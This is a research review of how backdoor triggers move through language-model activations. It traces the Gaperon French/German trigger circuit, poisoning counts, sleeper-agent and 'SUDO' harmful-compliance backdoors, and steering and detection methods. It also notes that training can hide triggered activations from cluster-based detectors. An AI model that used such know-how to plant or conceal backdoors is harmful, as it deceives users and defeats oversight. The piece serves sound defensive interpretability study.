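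Researchers calculate a backdoor direction in much the same way, so a model might resist a push along it a little less than a push in a mixed direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have other causes, such as general robustness learned in training, or later layers tending to move unusual activations back to the surface where ordinary ones lie.

In five of seven model families, each layer also tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream, according to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the vectors that layers add using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In those five families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such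 opposition.

To test whether a layer's contribution caused the next layer's response, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that contribution from zero to double its normal size. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as the contribution grew. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the missing direction, especially early in the network.

The correction is selective. If a small push Δ enters a layer along a suitable direction, it leaves as approximately

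Δ + λΔ

where λ measures the layer's response. With λ = −1 the push vanishes, and with λ = 0.5 it grows by half. In cases where one layer was correcting another, the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output had values of λ clustered around these two numbers. A single layer can therefore draw states together along some directions while spreading them apart along others.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) point out in *Hallucination Basins* that if every layer of a language model drew all states together, the model's outputs would collapse and it would lose the information in its input. An attractor created by a backdoor could therefore operate only in certain regions, layers and directions.

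Cancellation between neighbouring layers probably doesn't cause plateaus, since Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2 or Phi, and both have plateaus. It also doesn't show that the model is heading for a particular state. But it complicates steering experiments. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very large pushes because it has to overwhelm the cancellation. A backdoor direction may matter even if a small push along it has no effect, because the next layer may have cancelled the push.

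### Where displaced activations return

Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", moved its activations to points on a grid, and tracked the activations through later layers. The grid spanned the two directions in which activations varied most across prompts and layers.

Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back toward the usual path. Those displaced at layer 0 took widely varying routes and often ended far from the usual path, and those displaced at layer 31 ended up even further away. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so an activation displaced at layer 31 has almost no computation left in which to recover. The failure at layer 0 is more informative because those activations still had the whole network to pass through. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the attractor-like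 behaviour to the "lower layers" in their abstract, but in their results recovery was strongest in the middle of the network.

The plane covers two of 4,096 dimensions. Placing an activation on the grid also meant setting it to the average in every other direction, which removed much of what distinguished this prompt from others. An activation could return to the usual path in the plane and still have lost the meaning of the sentence. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it can't show whether activations recover their own content or just return to a path that most text follows. A single path shared by all text wouldn't help explain a backdoor, which needs at least two regions that keep triggered and clean states apart.

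### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues looked for separate regions of this sort in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method starts with an activation x and draws a circle through it:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a direction at right angles to x. The circle passes through x at θ = 0° and −x at θ = 180°. Every point on the circle has the same length, so the test changes only the activation's direction.

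They then ran the points on this circle through several layers, which turned the circle into a new closed curve. They measured the curve's speed, which is how far the output moves for a small change in θ. The layers spread neighbouring states apart where the speed is high, which Finlayson and colleagues call expansion, and compress them relative to the rest of the circle where it is low. In some experiments they also removed the preceding text, leaving only the marker that begins a sequence. Attention then had no earlier words to restore a disturbed state from, so any correction had to come mainly from the feedforward blocks.

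Natural activations, taken from ordinary web text and other documents, lay in low-speed basins, with peaks about 90° away on either side. Artificial activations with matching statistics also lay in such basins, so this alone doesn't make natural ones special. But when the circle passed through two activations, the speed rose to a barrier between two natural ones, while two artificial ones generally shared a single basin. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, had already found that artificial activations in GPT-2 lacked the plateaus of real ones.

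Finlayson and colleagues used 128 new natural pairs to test how well barrier height distinguishes natural pairs from artificial ones. They measured this by AUROC, here the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, with 0.5 being chance. It ranged from 0.938 to 0.996 across three models and two types of artificial activation. The speed profiles of single layers showed no significant difference, so the separation builds up over several layers, as the plateaus did in GPT-2 Large.

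These basins are weaker than those in the definition of an attractor, because speed inside them only has to be low relative to the barrier. Suppose a block of layers multiplies small distances by 1.5 near an activation and by 6 at the barrier. The activation lies in a basin by this measure, even though the block moves nearby activations apart. The directions of these activations would converge only if the vectors' lengths grew by a factor of more than 1.5.

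Natural activations generally keep growing in length, so the residual stream doesn't settle at a fixed point, although its direction might stabilise. Artificial activations that resembled natural ones often shrank instead. After more layers, their growth rate approached the natural one, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model moving them into more natural regions. This is better evidence of recovery than a low-speed basin is, because successive layers made the state behave more like a natural one.

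Finding a barrier between a triggered activation and a clean one would also be weak evidence of a backdoor attractor, because two clean activations usually have a barrier between them too. The barriers appear between randomly chosen natural activations, so a model must have a great many basins, perhaps for things as ordinary as different next words. The attractor hypothesis would have stronger support if many different triggered prompts shared a basin and similar clean prompts fell outside it.

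### Basins for refusal and for languages

Finlayson and colleagues found basins of this more general kind in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model. They calculated the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests and mapped the space along this direction at each token of the reply. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in a compliance basin, and many maps showed a shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", they lay in a deep refusal basin, often with a shallow one on the compliance side.

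They then asked about the sky again and steered only the first reply token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens also tended to lie in that basin. Researchers normally steer every token with a weaker push, so the lasting effect of this single push is consistent with the activations crossing a boundary into the basin.

But the model might also have kept refusing because it had begun to write a refusal, or because attention carried information from the altered activation at the first token to later tokens. Giving an unsteered model the same opening words would show how much of the continued refusal is due to the text alone.

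Finlayson and colleagues averaged the activations of English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and used the differences between the averages as steering directions. In maps of the next few layers, each language's activations sat in their own basin. The English basin was by far the largest, perhaps because English dominated the training data. When the researchers moved activations from English toward Chinese, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese as these entered the Chinese basin.

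If steering works by moving a state into another basin, a fixed push will sometimes fall short and sometimes go too far. Finlayson and colleagues therefore adjusted the push for each token so that the state landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this adaptive method with two fixed strengths and an oracle that tried different strengths and kept the best for each token. The table shows what share of next tokens were Chinese and what share were clearly not Chinese; the rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either language. Each test used 10,000 English tokens from either Wikipedia or FineWeb, a collection of web text that they hadn't used to tune the fixed strength.

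| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb | Not Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the fixed strength. Aiming for the basin added another percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and about three on FineWeb. This gain was statistically significant, so the map contains useful information about how the model will behave, but the basin may not be the cause. Activations start at different distances from the Chinese side, so any sensible rule that adjusted the push to the starting point might beat a fixed push, and the comparison didn't include such a rule that ignored the basins. The oracle also did considerably better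 on Wikipedia, so the bottom of the basin is often not the best place to aim.

### Commitment to a false answer

The second kind of time in a language model is the position in the generated text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used it to study hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, 61 prompts and sampled 20 answers to each. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw and sometimes named Yangon. The prompt was identical each time, so the difference must have come from the random choice of tokens.

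Akarlar then copied activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. Copying from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination most often at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction produced a correct answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that the hallucinated state has the more stable basin, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

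The peak figures are unreliable, however. Each comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, and Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers. In a separate part of the study, the same patch at layer 20 caused hallucinations in 58.3% of trials instead of 87.5%. The asymmetry remains at the lower figure, but its size is uncertain.

The 87.5% corruption rate may also have a simpler cause. When Akarlar reran the prompts without patching anything, the model was correct only 10.4% of the time, so any patch that disrupted a correct run might easily have led to a hallucination. The study included controls for correction, such as copying a correct activation from an unrelated prompt, which fixed the answer in 12.5% of trials, but it had no matching control for corruption. Without one, we can't tell whether the hallucinated activation pulled the model into a basin or just disrupted the correct run.

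Akarlar also tried removing a direction associated with hallucination, and the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. An attractor would produce this recovery, but so might the model's own false answer if it was still in the context.

### Loops that feed on their own text

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to move a model out of a settled pattern of text. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted new text partway through, and clustered the results by meaning. In loops that kept adding to a transcript, about 40 tokens of well-chosen text were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run.

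That seems to suggest a shallow basin, but two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Many of the disturbed runs also drifted back, so Kaplanski counted how many left their original cluster right after the insertion and were still outside it at the end. With 400 inserted tokens, 36% did so when the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, and about half did when it kept everything. With 1,500 tokens and the full history, 75% to 80% did. How long a change lasted therefore depended partly on whether the text that caused it was still in the model's context.

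In another type of loop, each output replaced all the earlier text. Inserted text appeared to redirect almost every run, but mainly because it became the next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the same text without overwriting the model's own output, the share of redirected runs fell to between 12% and 32%.

Kaplanski warns that a seemingly stable cluster may be an artefact of sampling or the prompt template, and that clusters of text don't prove the model contains attractors. Both cautions apply to backdoors. If a trigger makes a model print one planted sentence, the outputs will form a tight cluster even if the model's activations never converge.

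## How does a trigger get from the prompt to the output?

Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, planted backdoors in language models and followed one trigger through a whole network, layer by layer. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", switch the models from English to French, and three others switch them to German. For each trigger, the training data included 25,600 English passages that changed language right after the Latin words, and the models saw each passage once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2%, 98.9% and 99.3% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest, and the German trigger 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%.

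A change of language is a convenient target behaviour to study because it is harmless and easy to measure. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model splits the trigger's three Latin words into nine tokens, three per word. The researchers put the trigger at the end of English prompts, so its ninth token was also the last token of the text, the position from which a model computes its next token.

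### Measuring what a component contributes

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Kulumba and colleagues took the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtracted the average logit of a set of English ones. This logit difference, LD, is positive when the model favours French. Its median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

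Their patching experiments copied one activation at a time from the triggered run into a corrupted run, in which noise replaced the trigger tokens' embeddings and returned the model to English. They measured how much of the gap between the two runs each patch closed:

recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the corrupted one, a gap of 6.4. If copying one activation raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 2.3, the patch has closed 3.2 of that gap, a recovery of 50%.

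They also patched in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the triggered one, and called the resulting loss of French signal "mitigation". Mitigation reaches 100% when the French signal falls to its level in the corrupted run, and exceeds 100% if the patched model favours English even more than in that run.

### Gathering nine tokens into one position

When Kulumba and colleagues restored the activations at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100% even at layer 0. When they restored only the last position, recovery was low in the earliest layers, then rose along an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5. They concluded that attention gathers the trigger information at the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7. Although the curve resembles a threshold, it isn't the kind an attractor would produce, because it shows at which layers the information arrives, not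 how the model responds to a stronger or weaker trigger.

Each layer has 32 attention heads, which take information from earlier positions in different ways. Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, so there is no single trigger-detecting head that a defender could delete. The ten strongest heads together accounted for 20% to 25%.

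They then changed the order of the words, keeping the three tokens inside each word in place:

| Word order | Prompts that switched to French |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (as planted) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens had a much larger effect. The median logit difference fell to −0.5, close to that of prompts with no Latin, and only 12% of shuffled prompts favoured French, compared with 98% of triggered ones. None of the 128 heads had a noticeable effect on the shuffled prompts. These prompts contain exactly the same tokens as the triggered ones, so the heads must be responding to the tokens' order.

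Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together in the residual stream. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why most word orders work, but not why reversing the words weakens the trigger. The researchers suspect that the reversed words sit at positions that later heads aren't tuned for.

The reversed trigger would be a good test for two separate states, but Kulumba and colleagues reported only its success rate. That rate can't show whether the model has an internal threshold, and neither can the success rate for the sentence fragments that Yang and colleagues tested.

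Triggers in other models also seem to be processed somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied a sleeper agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the other prompt tokens attended little to them. The pattern was clearest when the target behaviour was one fixed sentence and weaker when it was writing insecure code, which still depends on what the user asked for. The comparison with Gaperon is loose because the sleeper agent's trigger came before the prompt instead of after it, and because they averaged attention over layers 12 to 19, well after the layers where most of the gathering happens in Gaperon.

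### Noise as a source of error

The choice of noise affects these results. Kulumba and colleagues first used random Gaussian noise, a common choice in patching experiments. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had compared this method with swapping in other real tokens and warned that noise can disrupt a model more generally. It often did so in Gaperon. In 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues read, the corrupted model wrote repeated characters, scraps of code or web-page tags instead of English.

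They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with Gaussian noise and 47% with common words. They attribute this difference to the Gaussian noise, which they say corrupts the other trigger positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 read meaningless values from them and distort the restored signal.

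This check doesn't change the general order of events, but it leaves us less certain when the gathering stage starts. If 47% is the better figure, the last position already holds a good deal of useful information by layer 3.

Another of their experiments also makes the boundaries of this stage less clear. They hid the trigger tokens from attention in some layers. Hiding them in layer 0 alone stopped the switch, so the earliest layer matters too. Hiding them in only the last few layers had no effect, but the signal gradually weakened as they extended the range of layers back toward layer 17. Some information from the trigger therefore seems to reach the last position long after layer 7.

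### Crossing the middle layers

Attention at layer 17 is the only component between layers 8 and 30 that adds much to the French signal on its own. Yet corrupting the last position at any one of these layers stops the model from switching to French, so the signal is present throughout.

Kulumba and colleagues looked for the signal by training a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probability they assigned to French was near zero in layers 17 to 26 and rose to about 1 only at the end. They describe this as a detour, in which the signal crosses the middle of the network in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that normally separates French from English.

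They also give a reason to doubt that the signal is "orthogonal" to the natural French direction. To find that direction at a layer, they subtracted each English sentence's activation from that of its French translation and averaged the 30 differences. The average is meaningful only if the differences point roughly the same way. The differences did so in layers 0 to 5 but not in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, so those later layers had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. For this reason, Kulumba and colleagues rely on their patching experiments as the main evidence for the circuit.

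The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language of the output. They were trained on sentences already written in French or English, so they could succeed that way. A triggered prompt is English text with three Latin words at the end, so a probe that classifies it as English may be right about the input but miss the language the model is about to write in.

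The probe result still means that a defender who scanned the middle layers for signs of ordinary French would miss this backdoor. It also counts against one simple version of the attractor hypothesis, in which the trigger pushes the model straight into an ordinary language basin like those Finlayson and colleagues mapped in Llama. If that happened early, the middle layers should have looked more like they do on French text. The trigger could still lead to a region of its own, but a probe for French can't show whether one exists.

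### Turning the signal into French

The feedforward block in layer 31, the last in the network, turns most of the signal into French. Patching its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 contributed the next most, about 22%, but this varied widely between prompts. Switching off that layer's attention didn't reliably stop the backdoor, and Kulumba and colleagues say the attention's role is unclear.

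They add the two figures to get 84% and attribute the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. The sum is only a rough guide. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) showed that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether that component's effect depends on the others. This dependence can be small, as in a well-known GPT-2 circuit where changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Nobody has run the equivalent test on layers 17 and 31 of Gaperon, so the 62% may already include some of layer 17's effect.

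The whole signal passes through the last trigger position. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that position at one layer at a time. With Gaussian noise, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer, and with common words it was around 95% at the three layers they retested. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect.

Part of this bottleneck comes from the design of every transformer. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so corrupting that position at layer 31 would disrupt any behaviour. The result at layer 5 is more informative because the other eight trigger tokens were still intact and attention had 26 more layers to read them again. The model didn't rebuild the signal, but a disturbance this large could also have pushed the state out of a basin.

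### Borrowed language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether a backdoor produces French through its own components or through those the model already has. It compares the two possibilities in Gaperon models of all three sizes.

To find the heads that matter for a trigger, the researchers made ten fake triggers for each language, all Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. They copied each head's average output on real triggers into runs with fake ones and measured how much more probable the first word of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that matter for ordinary language choice, they used no triggers and copied head outputs from runs where the earlier text was in the target language into runs where it was in English.

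The researchers then took the top ten heads from each list and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would give an index below 0.01. In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Italian and Spanish relied on many of the same heads even though neither language had a trigger, so these heads are part of how the model normally processes language and not a by-product of the poisoning.

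The shared heads also behave similarly after a trigger and after ordinary text in the corresponding language. For one head in layer 27 of the 8B model, the average output after the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the average output after ordinary French text, while outputs for different languages were nearly unrelated. Layer 27 comes just after the layers where the probes detect English, so the triggered state may start to resemble ordinary French around there.

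These important heads lie mostly in the upper part of the network, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found the gathering heads in layers 3 to 7. The two results are compatible because the comparison of heads favours those that influence the choice of language, which can act long after the model has recognised the trigger. When the researchers who compared heads patched whole layers instead, they too found that the trigger signal formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. A head in layer 17 also stood out for both triggers in the 8B model, which fits the contribution Kulumba and colleagues measured from that layer's attention.

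Overlap doesn't prove that the backdoor needs these heads. Removing the shared ones made German continuations less probable in all three models, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, removing them made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the larger models trained on so much French that they learned several ways to produce it. The evidence that triggers reuse the heads for ordinary language is therefore weakest for the French trigger, the one whose path Kulumba and colleagues traced.

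### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics*, published by the same group in September 2026, breaks the activations into smaller parts, called features, using sparse autoencoders trained on a layer's attention output, feedforward output, and residual stream. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggers it catches with the share of its activity that comes from triggers, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

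They then tested whether the features controlled the model's behaviour. In the ablation test, they set a group of up to ten candidate features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model changed language. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model continued in the target language. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, using autoencoders trained on extra examples of the triggers. Ablation figures are drops in percentage points, and the best values in a row may come from different autoencoders.

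| Trigger | Where the features lie | Best F1 | Drop from ablation | Switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Feedforward block | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German | Feedforward block | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

All three places contain near-perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream control the behaviour. Judging by the circuit, the likely reason is that much of the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, so removing what one block adds leaves everything that earlier layers wrote. A defender could therefore use a perfect detector in the attention output to raise an alarm, but not to disable the backdoor.

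One of these autoencoders produced the strongest French results in both ablation and steering. Ablation with it reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to zero. Steering with it switched 89% of untriggered prompts to French. The researchers had set it to use only about one feature per token, so deleting its trigger features removed much of what it preserved from each activation. After ablation, the model still wrote recognisable English in 89% of the French cases and 97% of the German ones, which suggests that the ablation didn't simply break it.

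The steering result is less reliable. The table reports the best of several autoencoders, and another one trained at the same place with four times as many features switched only 4% of prompts to French. In a separate layer-by-layer series, French steering peaked at 54%, at layer 22.

Steering toward German failed throughout that series; its success rate never exceeded 1%. The researchers think this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data. But when they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one feature at layer 15 switched 93% of prompts to German, and another switched 91% to French. This complicates their explanation, because it shows that the model can be steered into German quite easily, though not with the features that respond to the German trigger. Those features may be necessary for the switch but not enough to cause it.

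The two triggers also share some features. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one feature that detected both triggers well, while the smallest model had none in ten layers. At layer 15, in the autoencoder with the strongest French results, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. That feature's activity alone can't determine which language comes next, so the model probably represents the presence of a trigger partly separately from the language to write in.

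After layer 31, the switch to French has already been made, and the features reflect it without controlling it. The best French feature in these layers was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with these late features switched the output language on at most 3% of prompts. Deleting them didn't reduce the French rate, which rose from 71% to 77%.

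### Testing for recovery in Gaperon

These experiments show that a signal from the trigger travels through the network and affects the output, partly through heads the model already used to choose a language. A circuit can explain both findings without an attractor. A simple direction can too, since steering along one can produce French without the trigger. An attractor would have to correct small disturbances, and none of the Gaperon studies tested for that. Patching a whole activation or deleting a feature removes too much of the signal to count as a small disturbance. The steering experiments report only the best of four strengths, so they don't show how the response changes with strength.

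To test whether the triggered state is an attractor, a researcher could run a triggered prompt and, at layer 10, replace the activation at the last position with a blend of 70% triggered and 30% clean. At layer 30, the activation would still be about 70% of the way to the triggered state if the signal is additive, but closer to 100% if the state is an attractor. The researcher would have to measure this before layer 31, because the last feedforward block might produce fluent French in both cases. They would also have to block attention to the trigger tokens after layer 10. Otherwise the last position could collect more of the signal from those tokens around layer 17, which would look like the weakened signal recovering on its own.

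The evidence also comes from one family of models, Gaperon, with a harmless behaviour planted during pretraining. Within that family, Kulumba and colleagues traced the three-stage circuit for only one trigger in one model. They tried to trace the German trigger too, but the results were too noisy to interpret, and autoencoders for the 24B model didn't train reliably.

A language switch may be an unusually easy behaviour to trace. Any bilingual model already chooses a language at every token, so the trigger only has to change that choice. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code has to put a flaw where it fits and keep the rest of the program working, which may involve many positions and layers. Safety training may also have suppressed the behaviour that a harmful trigger needs to produce. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether such backdoors would reuse existing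 circuits or need new ones.

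## Do triggered prompts gather in one region, and do different backdoors share it?

If a trigger moves a model into an attractor, the activations from very different triggered prompts should end up close together. Researchers have known since 2018 that triggered activations often lie apart from clean ones, which is a weaker property. More recent work suggests that backdoors with different triggers and target behaviours rely on some of the same internal features, so several backdoors might share a single region.

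### Separate activations in poisoned data

The first methods to use this separation cleaned the training data of image classifiers. If an attacker adds stickers to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs, the speed-limit class contains both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. The network gives both the same label, but it recognises the speed-limit signs by their numbers and the stop signs by their stickers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed finding the poisoned images by clustering the network's activations.

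Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looked along a single direction instead. Their method takes the activations of all the examples with one label, measures each from the group's average, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. An example with activation h then gets the score

|h · v|

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. The choice of direction matters. When Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones, neither the length of the activations nor a random direction separated the two groups well, but a particular direction did. Tran and colleagues think this happens because training amplifies the trigger's signal, which is very useful for predicting the label.

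*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* called this a property of "all known backdoor attacks", but a reviewer objected that the experiments didn't test whether harmless outliers would fool the method. Photographs taken at night, for example, might also form a separate group without a backdoor. A backdoor can also work without forming an obvious cluster. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), an attacker can defeat detectors of this kind by adding a term to the training loss that penalises separation between triggered and clean activations.

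In the toy language models of *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, the trigger had its own region after the first layer. Some clustering was inevitable, because the researchers recorded activations at the second word of each pair, and in triggered pairs that word was always the trigger. However, they chose the axes of their plot using only pairs without the trigger, so the axes weren't selected to show separation. They also compared the model with one that had no backdoor, and the trigger had a state of its own only in the backdoored model.

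Reaching that region wasn't enough to make the model switch to negative words, which was the target behaviour. The trigger no longer had this effect when the researchers replaced the output of any one of the model's three feedforward blocks with its average, so the later blocks also had to act on the signal.

### The backdoor direction

In language models, researchers often summarise the separation as a backdoor direction. For n prompts and a trigger t, the direction at layer ℓ is

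d_ℓ = (1/n) Σ_i [ x_ℓ(p_i + t) − x_ℓ(p_i) ]

Here p_i is a prompt and x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, usually at the last token. Averaging cancels most of the prompt-specific variation and leaves the average change caused by the trigger.

Any phrase has a direction in this sense, even "copper lantern" in an unpoisoned model, because adding words to a prompt almost always changes the activations. The direction also doesn't show whether triggered activations have drawn together. Suppose two clean prompts have activations 10 units apart, and the trigger moves both by the same 50 units. A linear probe could easily tell the triggered pair from the clean pair, but the triggered activations would still be 10 units apart. In an attractor, that distance would shrink from layer to layer, perhaps to 3 units. A probe or clustering plot can't distinguish these cases, because either method can separate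 triggered prompts from clean ones even when the trigger shifts every activation equally.

A backdoor direction is more informative when researchers use it to change a model's behaviour. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues did this with image classifiers built from transformer layers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). On average across 33 backdoored models, adding the direction at every position made the classifier assign the attacker's label to 93.7% of clean images. Subtracting it raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.

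They also tried adding the direction only at the position from which the network reads its answer. This had little effect in the early layers, then became effective over two or three layers, much as the trigger signal in Gaperon reached the last position over a few layers. For triggers that varied from image to image, a fixed direction was less effective in the early layers, perhaps because the network had not yet turned the different versions of the trigger into a common signal. If it does so later, that would be a kind of convergence, but only of the signal, not the whole activation.

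### A switch built from attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Backdoor Attribution* (2025). The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They planted three backdoors, each in a separate copy of each model. Lines of verse made the model mislabel news articles, "Current year: 2024" made it answer every request with the same refusal, and the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

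Yu and colleagues first trained small non-linear classifiers to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the activation at the last token. From layer 1 onward, these classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, and after about layer 17 it worked across most of the rest of the network. They conclude that the backdoor's features gradually converge on a common pattern.

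An additive shift that persists through the layers would produce the same result. Yu and colleagues also report no test on an unpoisoned model, where a date or verse in the prompt would probably be just as easy to detect from the activations.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that contribute to the target behaviour. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, copied that average into clean runs, and measured how much more probable the planted output became. They ranked the heads by this increase and switched off the top 32, about 3% of the total, on triggered prompts.

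They also summed the average outputs of these 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector". Unlike the backdoor direction, this vector includes whatever the heads write regardless of the prompt, because they didn't subtract the heads' average output on clean prompts. They added the vector to the residual stream on clean prompts and subtracted it on triggered ones, at one layer at a time. The table gives attack success rates, using the best layer for the vector.

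| Model | Target behaviour | Triggered | Triggered, 32 heads off | Triggered, vector subtracted | Clean, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
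| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Switching off about 3% of the heads cuts the success rate by more than 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the refusal backdoor hardly weakened. According to the paper's abstract, the drop of more than 90% is a general result.

The vector had a larger effect in most cases. Yu and colleagues compared it with vectors made from randomly chosen heads, which produced the target behaviour on at most 6.7% of clean prompts and lowered success on triggered prompts by at most about 10 percentage points. The selected heads therefore carry something specific to the backdoor that can partly or wholly replace the trigger. That meets the test of sufficiency, but they added the vector at only one strength, so their results don't establish whether the model has a threshold.

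Subtracting the vector was also less effective than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model wrote the exact planted sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated the experiment with the fixed refusal. At the layer where the success rate by that measure was lowest in Llama-2, 69.5% of the answers were a slightly shortened version of the same refusal.

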